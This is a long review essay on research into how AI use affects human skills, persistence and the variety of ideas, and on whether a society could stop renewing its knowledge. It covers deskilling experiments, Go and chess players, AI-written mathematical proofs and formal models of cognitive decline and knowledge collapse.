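*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States, each lasting about 15 minutes. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?" The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and both groups did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The second experiment repeated the first with better controls, and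 the third used reading comprehension questions.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) | Gap in solving, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 0.45 |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 0.20 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could reach three by using the AI's answers, so more weak solvers stayed in that group. In the second experiment, they screened people beforehand with an unaided test. The gap in solving shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

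Even the 6-point gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's ability declined. The control group had just practised on 11 problems, while many people in the AI group had practised on few or none, so part of the gap may be learning that the AI users missed.

The skipping is more worrying, because willingness to keep trying affects everything a person learns. Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. People who get answers in seconds may come to feel that unaided work takes too long, and people who never struggle through a problem may not find out what they can do. If either is right, AI could make people worse at many things without damaging any skill or basic ability. But each experiment measured persistence on the same kind of problem the AI had just been solving, so the experiments do not show that the reluctance spreads to other kinds of task.

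They also cannot show whether the effect lasts. According to the South China Morning Post's *Is artificial intelligence causing a rise in natural human stupidity?* (2026), the AI tools worsened people's results "in the long run", but participants took the test immediately after losing the AI, so the effect might have gone an hour later.

### Answers and hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used it. The 61% who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group, so the whole deficit was among people who had mostly asked for answers.

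However, people chose for themselves how to use the AI, which makes the groups hard to compare. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used it, solved 89% of the test problems, well above the control group's 77%. Having access to an AI they didn't use is unlikely to have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or motivated to begin with, and those who asked for answers may have been less so. The groups scored similarly on the test beforehand, but it had only three easy problems. Asking for hints may well be better for learning, but a trial would have to assign people to hints or answers at random to measure by how much.

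### Evidence from schools and colleges

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school to practise mathematics with or without GPT-4 for one semester. Students with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in an exam without it. A third group used a version that questioned them and filled gaps in their knowledge instead of giving answers. They did even better in practice and no worse than the control group in the exam. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) found, also in a randomised trial, a lasting deficit among undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework. Several separate research teams have therefore found that relying on AI can weaken particular skills.

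Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for the same effect outside experiments, in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by moving things on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% among college students, 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change among fifth-graders. In a separate placement test, students sped up on word problems only when unsupervised.

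In supervised tests, students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25%, again relative to graph problems. Entrepreneur's *Is ChatGPT Dulling Your Brain?* reports that students were 25% less likely to answer correctly, which would be a much larger fall. A student who would have got 75% of problems right has odds of three to one. Cutting those odds by a quarter lowers her score to about 69%, whereas cutting her chance of answering correctly by a quarter would lower it to 56%. The estimate is also imprecise. It is based on 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

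Rismanchian and colleagues could not observe whether students used AI, so they inferred it. The inference is strong, because the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85% in unsupervised tests over the same period, while students did worse in supervised ones. A change in the curriculum would not explain that difference. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, the company behind ALEKS, so an independent analysis would be useful.

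This study has by far the longest record, but it provides little evidence about the mind in general. It compares performance on word problems with performance on graph problems, so it would not detect a decline in reasoning that affected both equally. Entrepreneur reports that performance on graph problems held steady, which suggests that students lost practice at one kind of problem but kept their other mathematical skills.

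### The dispute over brain measurements

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) used scalp electrodes to record brain activity in 54 adults as they wrote short essays in three sessions over several months. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 had no help. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, meaning that activity in different parts of the brain was least strongly linked. They also remembered their essays worst and felt the least ownership of them. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. Those who gave up ChatGPT did not fully return to normal, and the researchers called this lingering effect "cognitive debt".

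Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, dispute much of this. They calculate that a study with this design needs about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without clearly explaining how they chose the tests or corrected for false positives. They also counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a low count does not mean that a brain was less active. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group seemed to have more of these connections than the people who wrote unaided.

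The results on memory are easier to interpret, but they may show only that people find it hard to quote sentences they did not write. The search-engine group quoted their essays as accurately as the unaided group did, so using an outside tool did not by itself harm memory. The paper is inconsistent about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

Even if the measurements are sound, weaker brain connectivity during an assisted task is not evidence of damage, just as using your legs less when driving than when cycling is not evidence of muscle loss. Only the participants who stopped using ChatGPT could show whether the effect persisted, and nine people is a small sample. They also wrote on topics they had seen before, so familiarity could have changed their brain activity too.

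### Doctors who work with AI

Experienced professionals are a better test of deskilling than students, because they have already learned the skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI system that flags adenomas, the doctors found at least one in 28.4% of patients. Over the next three months, when they used the AI for only some patients, the rate among those examined without it was 22.4%, a fall of about a fifth. The comparison covered 1,443 examinations.

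The study had no comparison group of doctors who never had the AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had got used to waiting for the AI to flag something. Such a lapse of attention is just as dangerous for patients, but it may be much easier to reverse. The study did not withdraw the AI and follow the doctors afterwards to test this.

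Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise. A year is unusually long for research on AI, but they give no sample size or measure of the loss, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is. They also point out that supervising the AI requires the expertise the doctors are losing.

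Surveys cover more people but provide weaker evidence of cause and effect. According to *PAUSE* (2026), Gerlich found in a study of 666 people that those who used AI more did worse on critical thinking, especially if they were young. AI might have weakened their thinking, or people who dislike hard thinking might use AI more.

### Abilities that seem to resist change

Cash and colleagues accept that people who hand all the work to AI will fail to acquire skills or let existing ones decay. They are less worried about basic abilities, which have proved very hard to change. Brain-training programs, for example, make people better at the tasks they practise but do little for anything else. In a 1980 experiment, Ericsson, Chase and Faloon trained a student to repeat back 79 digits after hearing them once, up from seven at the start. His memory for letters stayed at about six, because he had learned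 to group digits into running times and dates and had not enlarged his working memory. If hundreds of hours of exercise do not raise a basic ability, it seems unlikely that a few hours less exercise each week will lower it.

The argument has a gap, because neglect can harm an ability even if extra practice doesn't improve it. Extra looking does not sharpen normal eyesight, but a baby born with dense cataracts may never see well unless surgeons remove them early. Brain training adds mental exercise to lives that already include plenty, so its results are little evidence of what happens to someone who has had a machine reason for her since she was three.

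Schooling is a closer comparison because it involves years of mental work that most people would not otherwise do. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raised IQ scores by one to five points. Cash and colleagues acknowledge this evidence and leave open whether offloading over many years, or in early childhood, could have a comparable negative effect. Pupils who attend school but let AI do the thinking may miss part of the benefit. Nobody knows how much of that benefit comes from the thinking and how much from the knowledge pupils pick up.

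*A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) warns that habitual offloading may deplete cognitive reserve, the brain's ability to keep working well despite ageing or disease. Such an effect would take decades to appear. Evidence from older adults who use everyday technology suggests the opposite, but these adults grew up without it.

Losing only particular skills could still be serious, because AI can take over so many kinds of work at once. Someone could lose her skill at writing, planning, diagnosis and argument one by one and end up unable to do much without help, even with her working memory intact.

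### AI that teaches

The Turkish students who used the version of GPT-4 that questioned them learned about as much as they would have from ordinary practice. Other studies have found gains. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared an AI tutor with well-taught classes for 194 physics students at Harvard. Tests straight after the lessons showed that students learned more from the tutor, in less time. *Coach not crutch* (Lira et al., 2025) found that people who practised writing with AI wrote better afterwards without it, even though they had put in less effort. The AI had given them good examples to imitate.

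Entrepreneur also describes a study of more than 200 Middlebury College undergraduates in which those who used AI as a tutor scored higher on tests than those who had it draft whole essays. Like the people who asked for hints about fractions, these students chose how to use AI, so the stronger students may have been more likely to use it as a tutor.

In the Turkish trial, the helpful tutor and the harmful assistant used the same underlying model, but the researchers had set them up differently. More capable AI therefore need not weaken people's abilities. But a tutor that withholds answers helps only students who keep using it. When Liu and colleagues let adults use AI however they liked, most asked for the answer, and a pupil whose tutor won't give answers can usually open another chatbot.

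### Is the mind like a muscle?

Luke Barr, a neurologist and chief medical officer of the company SensIQ, compares the brain to a muscle that weakens without use (quoted in Nguyen, 2025, *Are AI Tools Changing How Our Brains Process Information?*). He expects reliance on AI to dull working memory, attention and reasoning.

Comparing the mind to a muscle works for skills, which fade with disuse, but not for how training one ability affects others. Someone who strengthens her legs by cycling can also climb stairs more easily, because both use the same muscles. Mental training rarely carries over like that, as the case of the student who learned to recall 79 digits shows. Doing crosswords is therefore unlikely to make up for no longer working out arguments, and losing the ability to do long division should not make people worse at judging character.

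The comparison also suggests that effort builds ability, and some evidence fits this. Cash and colleagues describe experiments in which people researched a topic with either a search engine or AI and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used AI spent less time, learned less and gave briefer and less helpful advice. But the people in Lira and colleagues' study improved with less effort. Effort seems to help when the person is thinking about the material she needs to learn. Working out what five web pages have in common is useful effort, but staring at a blank page may not be.

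A foreign language is a better comparison. A woman who spoke fluent Portuguese at 25 and then never used it will struggle to speak it at 50, but her memory for faces will be unaffected, and she will probably relearn Portuguese faster than she first learned it. A child who has no language in her early years could suffer lasting harm. If AI use works in the same way, adults can let some skills lapse without much harm, and the main concern is children who rely on AI before they develop those skills.

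### A model of decades of AI use

No experiment has followed people for long enough to show whether losses of skill eventually affect general reasoning. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, explore the possibility mathematically. They represent a person by her fluid intelligence, *X*, and her crystallized intelligence, *Y*, both on a scale like that of IQ. Without AI, these change each year according to two equations:

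d*X*/d*t* = 8.37 − 0.244*X* + 0.125*Y*

d*Y*/d*t* = 2.13 − 0.155*Y* + 0.161*X*

The minus terms lower each quantity, and the last terms reflect that reasoning well helps a person acquire knowledge and that knowledge helps her reason. The researchers chose the numbers to produce a plausible adult life, in which a person starts at 100 on both scales at age 20 and approaches stable levels of about 88 for reasoning and 105 for knowledge.

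A third variable, *Z*, is machine capability, which rises quickly to a ceiling that depends partly on human ability and partly on *K*₀, the machine capability that is independent of people. AI can strengthen or weaken each of the four links in the equations. The size of the change is a chosen maximum multiplied by *R*⁴/(*R*⁴ + 1), where *R* is machine capability divided by a combined human score. AI has about 6% of its maximum effect when machines are half as capable as people, and 50% when they are equally capable.

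If AI changes only one link, reasoning and knowledge rise or fall together, because each supports the other. More interesting results appear when AI harms one link and helps another. Suppose it makes reasoning fade faster, with strength *n*, but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge, with strength *p*. Both abilities decline if *p* is less than *n*. Both improve if *p* is more than about 1.89 times *n*. In between, people know more but reason less well. With *n* at 0.5, the long-run changes in points are:

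| *p* | Fluid intelligence | Crystallized intelligence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −5.8 | −4.1 | Decline |
| 0.70 | −2.1 | +3.4 | Mixed |
| 1.20 | +2.3 | +12.2 | Augmentation |

The model can also lose its stable state. If AI weakens the link from reasoning to knowledge, people learn less, their reasoning gets less support from what they know, and they then learn less still. This decline normally settles at a lower level. But when the maximum weakening is 1.5 times the link's original strength, the stable state disappears once *K*₀ passes about 12. Near that threshold, a slight improvement in machines could start a decline in knowledge that doesn't stop above zero. As the threshold approaches, people take longer to recover from small setbacks, which might serve as a warning.

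Such a collapse requires an extreme assumption. If AI affects only this link, the maximum weakening must exceed 1.23 times the link's original strength. Any value above 1 means that good reasoning would hinder learning when AI has its full effect. With even more unusual settings, the model produces 31.5-year cycles in which fluid intelligence swings between about 9 and 43. Jolakoski and colleagues present these cycles only as a possibility that the model's structure allows.

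None of this is a forecast, because Jolakoski and colleagues varied the strength of AI's effects to see what would happen. They know of no multi-year record of AI users that could be used to estimate those effects. They model one average adult, which leaves out children and differences between people. They also cap machine capability at roughly the level of a well-educated adult, which excludes the far more capable systems that matter most over the long run.

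The model also assumes that losses spread. In its equations, knowledge supports reasoning, so anything that makes people know less must eventually make them reason less well. Cash and colleagues doubt that this kind of general damage occurs. Jolakoski and colleagues suggest following students and professionals over years of AI use and estimating the model's links from their results. Such a study could separate general decline from particular losses only if it also tested people on tasks they had never given to AI.

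## Does AI make human ideas more alike or add new ones?

People could keep all their skills and still come to think alike. If many people adopt the same ideas that nobody had before AI, their thinking could become more alike while the range of human ideas grows. To measure both effects, researchers have to compare people's ideas with one another's and with past ideas.

### Measuring variety

Most studies of homogenization compare texts. A program turns each story or idea into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One common measure of a group's variety is the average distance between its texts:

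*D* = 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ *d*(*i*, *j*)

Here *n* is the number of texts, *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between texts *i* and *j*, and the sum counts each pair once.

Suppose four writers each write a story about a lost letter. Let the distance between two stories be 1 if their plots differ and 0 if they match. Working alone, the writers think of four different plots, so all six pairs differ and *D* is 1. Readers rate the stories 4, 5, 5 and 8 out of 10. Then an AI suggests to each writer that the letter should arrive forty years late. Without seeing what the others choose, the three weaker writers each take the suggestion and get 7, while the fourth keeps her own plot and still gets 8. The average rating rises from 5.5 to 7.25 and nobody does worse, but only three of the six pairs now differ, so *D* falls to 0.5.

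Real models make people's ideas more alike in this way because, as *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025) argues, the models' good suggestions resemble one another. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues, who attribute this similarity to alignment training, the stage at which developers shape how a model responds. This training favours familiar answers and removes unusual ones, which are the most likely to contain new ideas.

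The average distance between ideas can stay almost the same when the rarest ideas disappear. If one writer in a group of 1,000 replaces a very strange idea with a common one, only 999 of the 499,500 distances between pairs change, or 0.2%. A study using this average could therefore report almost no homogenization despite the loss.

### Writing and brainstorming with AI

Doshi and Hauser (2024) found the same pattern as in the example when they gave some writers plot ideas from a language model. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that the ideas made individual stories more creative but different writers' stories more alike. In a study by Anderson and colleagues, described in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), people who brainstormed with ChatGPT also produced more similar ideas.

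These experiments show that AI can reduce variety, but they are weak evidence about when it will. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested only a few fixed combinations of AI system, task and users. If every writer in an experiment gets suggestions from the same model with the same instructions, some convergence is unsurprising.

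Switching between companies' models may not do much to reduce homogenization. *Seeing the Hivemind* cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, from three different companies, gave similar responses to the same creative tasks. Varied instructions look more promising. The study of AI personas extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by giving a model ten different characters to play. The model's 300 plots remained diverse when the researchers compared their embeddings. The researchers conclude that homogenization may come from everyone using AI in the same way rather than from a limit of the technology.

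That is encouraging for a classroom or a company, where someone can set up the personas, but less so for a hundred million people who type the same request into the same chatbot. Few of them have a reason to want an answer that differs from a stranger's. Giving each user several assistants could widen their choices, but *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) notes that extra assistants may also distract people.

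For the long run, it matters more whether people's ideas remain alike after they stop using AI. Qinghan Liu and colleagues tested this in *When ChatGPT is Gone* (2024) by having 61 college students do creative tasks over a week, some with ChatGPT and some without. The ChatGPT users did better while they had it, but their performance fell back to its starting level when they worked without it on the seventh day and again a month later. Their ideas still remained more alike than the other students'.

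This result comes from 61 students over one month, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily. The students may just have remembered the kind of answer ChatGPT gave to such tasks, and that memory could fade. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that people's unaided creative work may also get worse.

Evidence from outside the laboratory covers longer periods. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an analysis of 67.9 million research papers from 1980 to 2024 as another case in which AI helps individuals but narrows what the group does. Most of those years came before language models, so the pattern does not depend on chatbots. But the narrowing in science could have a different cause. AI methods work best where data are plentiful, so researchers who use them may crowd into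 those subjects without thinking more alike about them.

### What Go players learned

The best evidence that AI widens the range of human ideas comes from the board game Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. It used a Go program stronger than any human to compare each move's estimated chance of winning with that of the program's own choice. Professionals began to make significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and those new moves became more closely associated with good play.

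Some of this may be copying. A player who memorises a program's move and is the first to play it in a recorded game has made a novel move by this measure. But memorisation helps only briefly in Go, because an opponent can soon steer the game into a position that neither player has studied. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to break with tradition and explore for themselves. Their data are consistent with that explanation but cannot show what the players were thinking. The record also ends only five years after the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Professionals may have kept exploring since then, or they may have settled into a new orthodoxy learned from the programs.

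### Chess concepts from a machine

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023) tested more directly whether people can learn an idea first found in a machine. They searched AlphaZero's internal workings for chess concepts that seemed to go beyond human knowledge. Then they gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts and showed them AlphaZero's moves. All four got better at solving such positions.

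This is more than repeating a move, because a player has to recognise when the concept applies. But a grandmaster might develop a feel for the moves AlphaZero tends to choose without understanding why they work. Four players are also too few to separate the effect of the lesson from that of ordinary practice. Still, the experiment shows that the best human players can learn at least some of a superhuman system's knowledge, though not whether they could teach it to ordinary club players.

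People kept playing chess after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and professionals now prepare with programs that no human can beat. But according to *AI and jobs*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) studied 52,000 players who used AI to analyse their games and found that the players' openings became more alike. Some leading players have responded by taking up Chess960, a version that shuffles the back row into one of 960 arrangements and makes most memorised openings useless.

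A community that notices its ideas converging can sometimes reverse this by changing its rules. Chess players can do this easily because their rules are arbitrary, but judges who had all come to reason alike could not change the law arbitrarily just to make their reasoning more varied.

Tournament rules probably also help explain why players have learned from machines at all. Competitors may not consult a computer during a game, so they can use a machine's idea only if they have learned it beforehand. Writers face no such rule and can keep asking AI for plots without ever learning to invent similar ones themselves.

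### 722 manuscripts

Mathematics is now a test of whether people can learn from machines without a ban on assistance to force them to. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

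The model may also have chosen some of the questions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians told Scientific American they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, because these were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI is adding new questions to mathematics as well as answers.

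About 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Errors soon emerged outside these proofs. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

### What a machine check establishes

Lean's core is a small program called the kernel, which rejects any step that does not follow from the axioms and the steps before it. Programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another, so if they all accept a proof, that is strong evidence that it is valid.

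However, the kernel confirms only that the code proves the statement it contains. Someone still has to confirm that this statement expresses the problem mathematicians care about. The kernel also doesn't check the accompanying paper. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians who worked through the paper may therefore have been studying an argument that no machine had checked.

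### Who can follow the proofs

Readers have had widely varying success in understanding OpenAI's proofs. The best-understood result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that certain zeros of a function all have a real part of 1/2. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI's model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8, a weaker claim known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues explain that the number of primes below *x* therefore differs from the predicted number by roughly *x*^(7/8) at most.

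Number theorists understood much of the AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis within two weeks. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had expected such a proof to require them. It drew partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered, so the people best placed to understand it already knew much of the material.

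Other mathematicians have since built on the result, with very different amounts of understanding:

- *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives a new proof. A mathematician supplied the idea, an AI model wrote the first version and the mathematician improved it.
- *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) rests on OpenAI's formal proof and not on its text. Claude did much of the work, under the direction of a mathematician who posed the problem and worked through the proofs.
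- *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) takes OpenAI's theorem as an assumption without examining the proof at all.

Many of the other manuscripts are much harder to read. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) describes most of the 722 as "unreadable". The number theorist Dongryul Kim found that one of them, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, simplified his own work. But he said he did not know whether anybody understood it, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). In a similar case in mathematical physics, five physicists in November accepted OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between particles, has a sound mathematical basis. They had checked that the Lean statement matched the problem, but they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written argument, according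 to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

Even before AI, mathematicians relied on proofs that nobody fully understood. One is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry. It fills tens of thousands of pages, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that no human had understood all of it. But people wrote those pages, so someone once understood each part, whereas an AI proof may have no part that any person has thought through.

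### The Riemann hypothesis itself

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified that the statement and the proof were correct, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

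Alpöge admitted that he did not yet understand all of the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof in that state. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, so mathematicians wanted the explanation most. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard of Oxford said, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

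De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and claim that an argument is a proof only if people can share it and gain insight from it. By that definition, the hypothesis remained unproved even after the machines had checked the proof, which makes the definition odd for someone who wants to rely on the result. But they are right that the proof had so far given people little insight.

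People have started to explain the proof, with a lot of help from AI. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that within five days a group at Anthropic, also working with Claude, had rewritten the 17 million lines in about 76,000. The shorter program doesn't explain the proof, but it leaves much less to search for people looking for an explanation. Rubinstein has also drafted a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. Its second version ran to 265 pages and still depended on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

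Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, may have found a second route to the Riemann Hypothesis because he worked without AI. He had spent almost 12 years on a draft that Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* puts at 900 pages. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, finds it credible and says it takes a completely different approach, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. The draft is unfinished and may fail. But if the AI's proof had appeared in 2015, Masullo might never have begun. Like the three writers, a mathematician who gives up a problem because an AI has solved it makes a reasonable choice, but the field may lose a different way of seeing the problem.

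### Temporary convergence and lasting loss

Even without AI, people's ideas converge and then diverge again. English poets wrote many sonnet sequences in the 1590s, and then the fashion passed. Newcomers often make their names by doing something different. Convergence caused by AI might also pass, unless newcomers rely on AI to find ways to be different.

If the four writers lost access to AI and then wrote stories with four different plots, their earlier stories would have been alike only because they took the same shortcut. If an editor asked each of them for five plots without AI, and three could offer only variations on a letter that arrives late, those three would have lost some of their own range. The population would lose range only if nobody else could think of the missing plots and new writers no longer encountered them in books or lessons. Most studies measure how similar people's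 first ideas are, which cannot distinguish a habit from a loss of range. Researchers could look for a loss by asking people for several ideas without AI and comparing those who learned to write before chatbots with those who learned afterwards.

Ideas that begin with machines broaden human thinking if people can take them further. If number theorists teach their students the method behind the quasi-Riemann proof, and a student uses it unaided to prove something that no AI has proved, the range of human thinking will have grown. If the students can only cite the theorem, or ask another model to extend it, they will have more results to work with but no new way of thinking. Whether anyone makes the effort to develop these ideas will depend partly on what universities and journals reward. The early signs from number theory are good, but they come from a proof built out of ideas that people already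 had. A proof built on unfamiliar concepts would be much harder for people to take further.

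## Can a society stop renewing its knowledge?

A community has to keep working to keep its knowledge current, because diseases change and programming languages get new versions. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a community whose members gradually stop doing this work because AI gives them good advice. They define "knowledge collapse" as a stable state in which the community's shared general knowledge has vanished.

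### How one person's effort teaches others

A doctor choosing a treatment needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as this patient's symptoms. The general knowledge is useful to every doctor, while the context-specific knowledge is useful only for this decision. The model treats the two as complements, so having more of one makes the other more valuable. It also assumes that context-specific knowledge is worth nothing on its own, since a doctor who has noted every symptom may still be unable to help if she doesn't understand the disease.

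People acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. An engineer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system and also learns something about the software that could help thousands of others if she posts it on a public forum. She does the work to fix her system and gains little from posting. If an AI system finds the bug for her, she can fix her system without that effort, so she never writes the post that others could have used.

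In the model, each person estimates one fact about the world in general and one about her own situation, and does best if both estimates are close to the truth. The precision of her context-specific knowledge is

*Y* = *Y*₀ + λ*e* + τ

where *Y*₀ is what she knows at the start, *e* is her effort, λ is how much she learns from it and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice. The precision of the community's general knowledge, *X*, changes from one period to the next according to

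1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + μ*Ie*) + Σ²

where μ is how much general knowledge each unit of effort produces, *I* is the size of the group that pools it and Σ² is how much the world changes in one period. Effort adds to general knowledge and change in the world makes some of it obsolete. AI accuracy appears only in the first equation, so AI affects general knowledge only by changing how much effort people make.

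### Why there can be a tipping point

When a community has little general knowledge, studying one's own case is less rewarding, so people make less effort and the community's knowledge declines further. Whether this decline continues to zero depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. In the model, collapse is a stable outcome if ε is above 4.

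The number 4 comes from comparing the effort people make with the effort needed to maintain knowledge when *X* is close to zero. Change in the world then removes an amount of knowledge proportional to *X*² each period, so the effort needed to replace it is also proportional to *X*². The reward for effort depends on the chance that the general estimate is close enough, which is proportional to √*X*, so people choose an effort proportional to *X* to the power ε/2. That power exceeds 2 when ε is above 4. If ε is 6, halving *X* cuts the effort needed to a quarter but the effort people make to an eighth, so knowledge keeps shrinking. If ε is 2, halving *X* only halves the effort people make, which is more than enough for knowledge to recover.

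When ε is above 4 and AI is not too accurate, a community can settle at either a high level of knowledge or zero, with a tipping point in between. As AI becomes more accurate, the high level falls and the tipping point rises until they meet. Beyond that accuracy, the community ends up at zero wherever it starts.

An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third. If people respond less sharply, general knowledge shrinks as AI improves but settles above zero. However, that level approaches zero as the AI's accuracy increases without limit, so the difference may matter less for AI far more capable than people.

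### An illustration with made-up numbers

The following simplified version, devised here and not taken from Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, shows the tipping point. Each period, a community loses a tenth of its knowledge, *G*, and gains 0.1 times its effort, *e*. The AI's accuracy, *a*, runs from 0 to 1:

*G*′ = 0.9*G* + 0.1*e*, where *e* = (1 − *a*)*G*²/(*G*² + 0.09)

Knowledge stops changing when *e* equals *G*. That happens at zero and wherever *G*² − (1 − *a*)*G* + 0.09 = 0, which gives

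*G* = [(1 − *a*) ± √((1 − *a*)² − 0.36)]/2

| AI accuracy | High level | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Above 0.4 | None | None |

A community whose knowledge has fallen to 0.12 recovers without AI but collapses with AI whose accuracy is 0.2. Once accuracy passes 0.4, the long-run level of knowledge drops straight from 0.30 to zero.

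The decline can be slow. If AI accuracy suddenly rose from 0 to 0.5, a community that started at 0.90 would still have 0.59 after ten periods. It would take 83 periods to fall below 0.10, and until then it could recover by giving up AI. If a period is a year, the community would have most of a century to change course, though people might not notice such a gradual loss. They would have less time in a faster-changing field.

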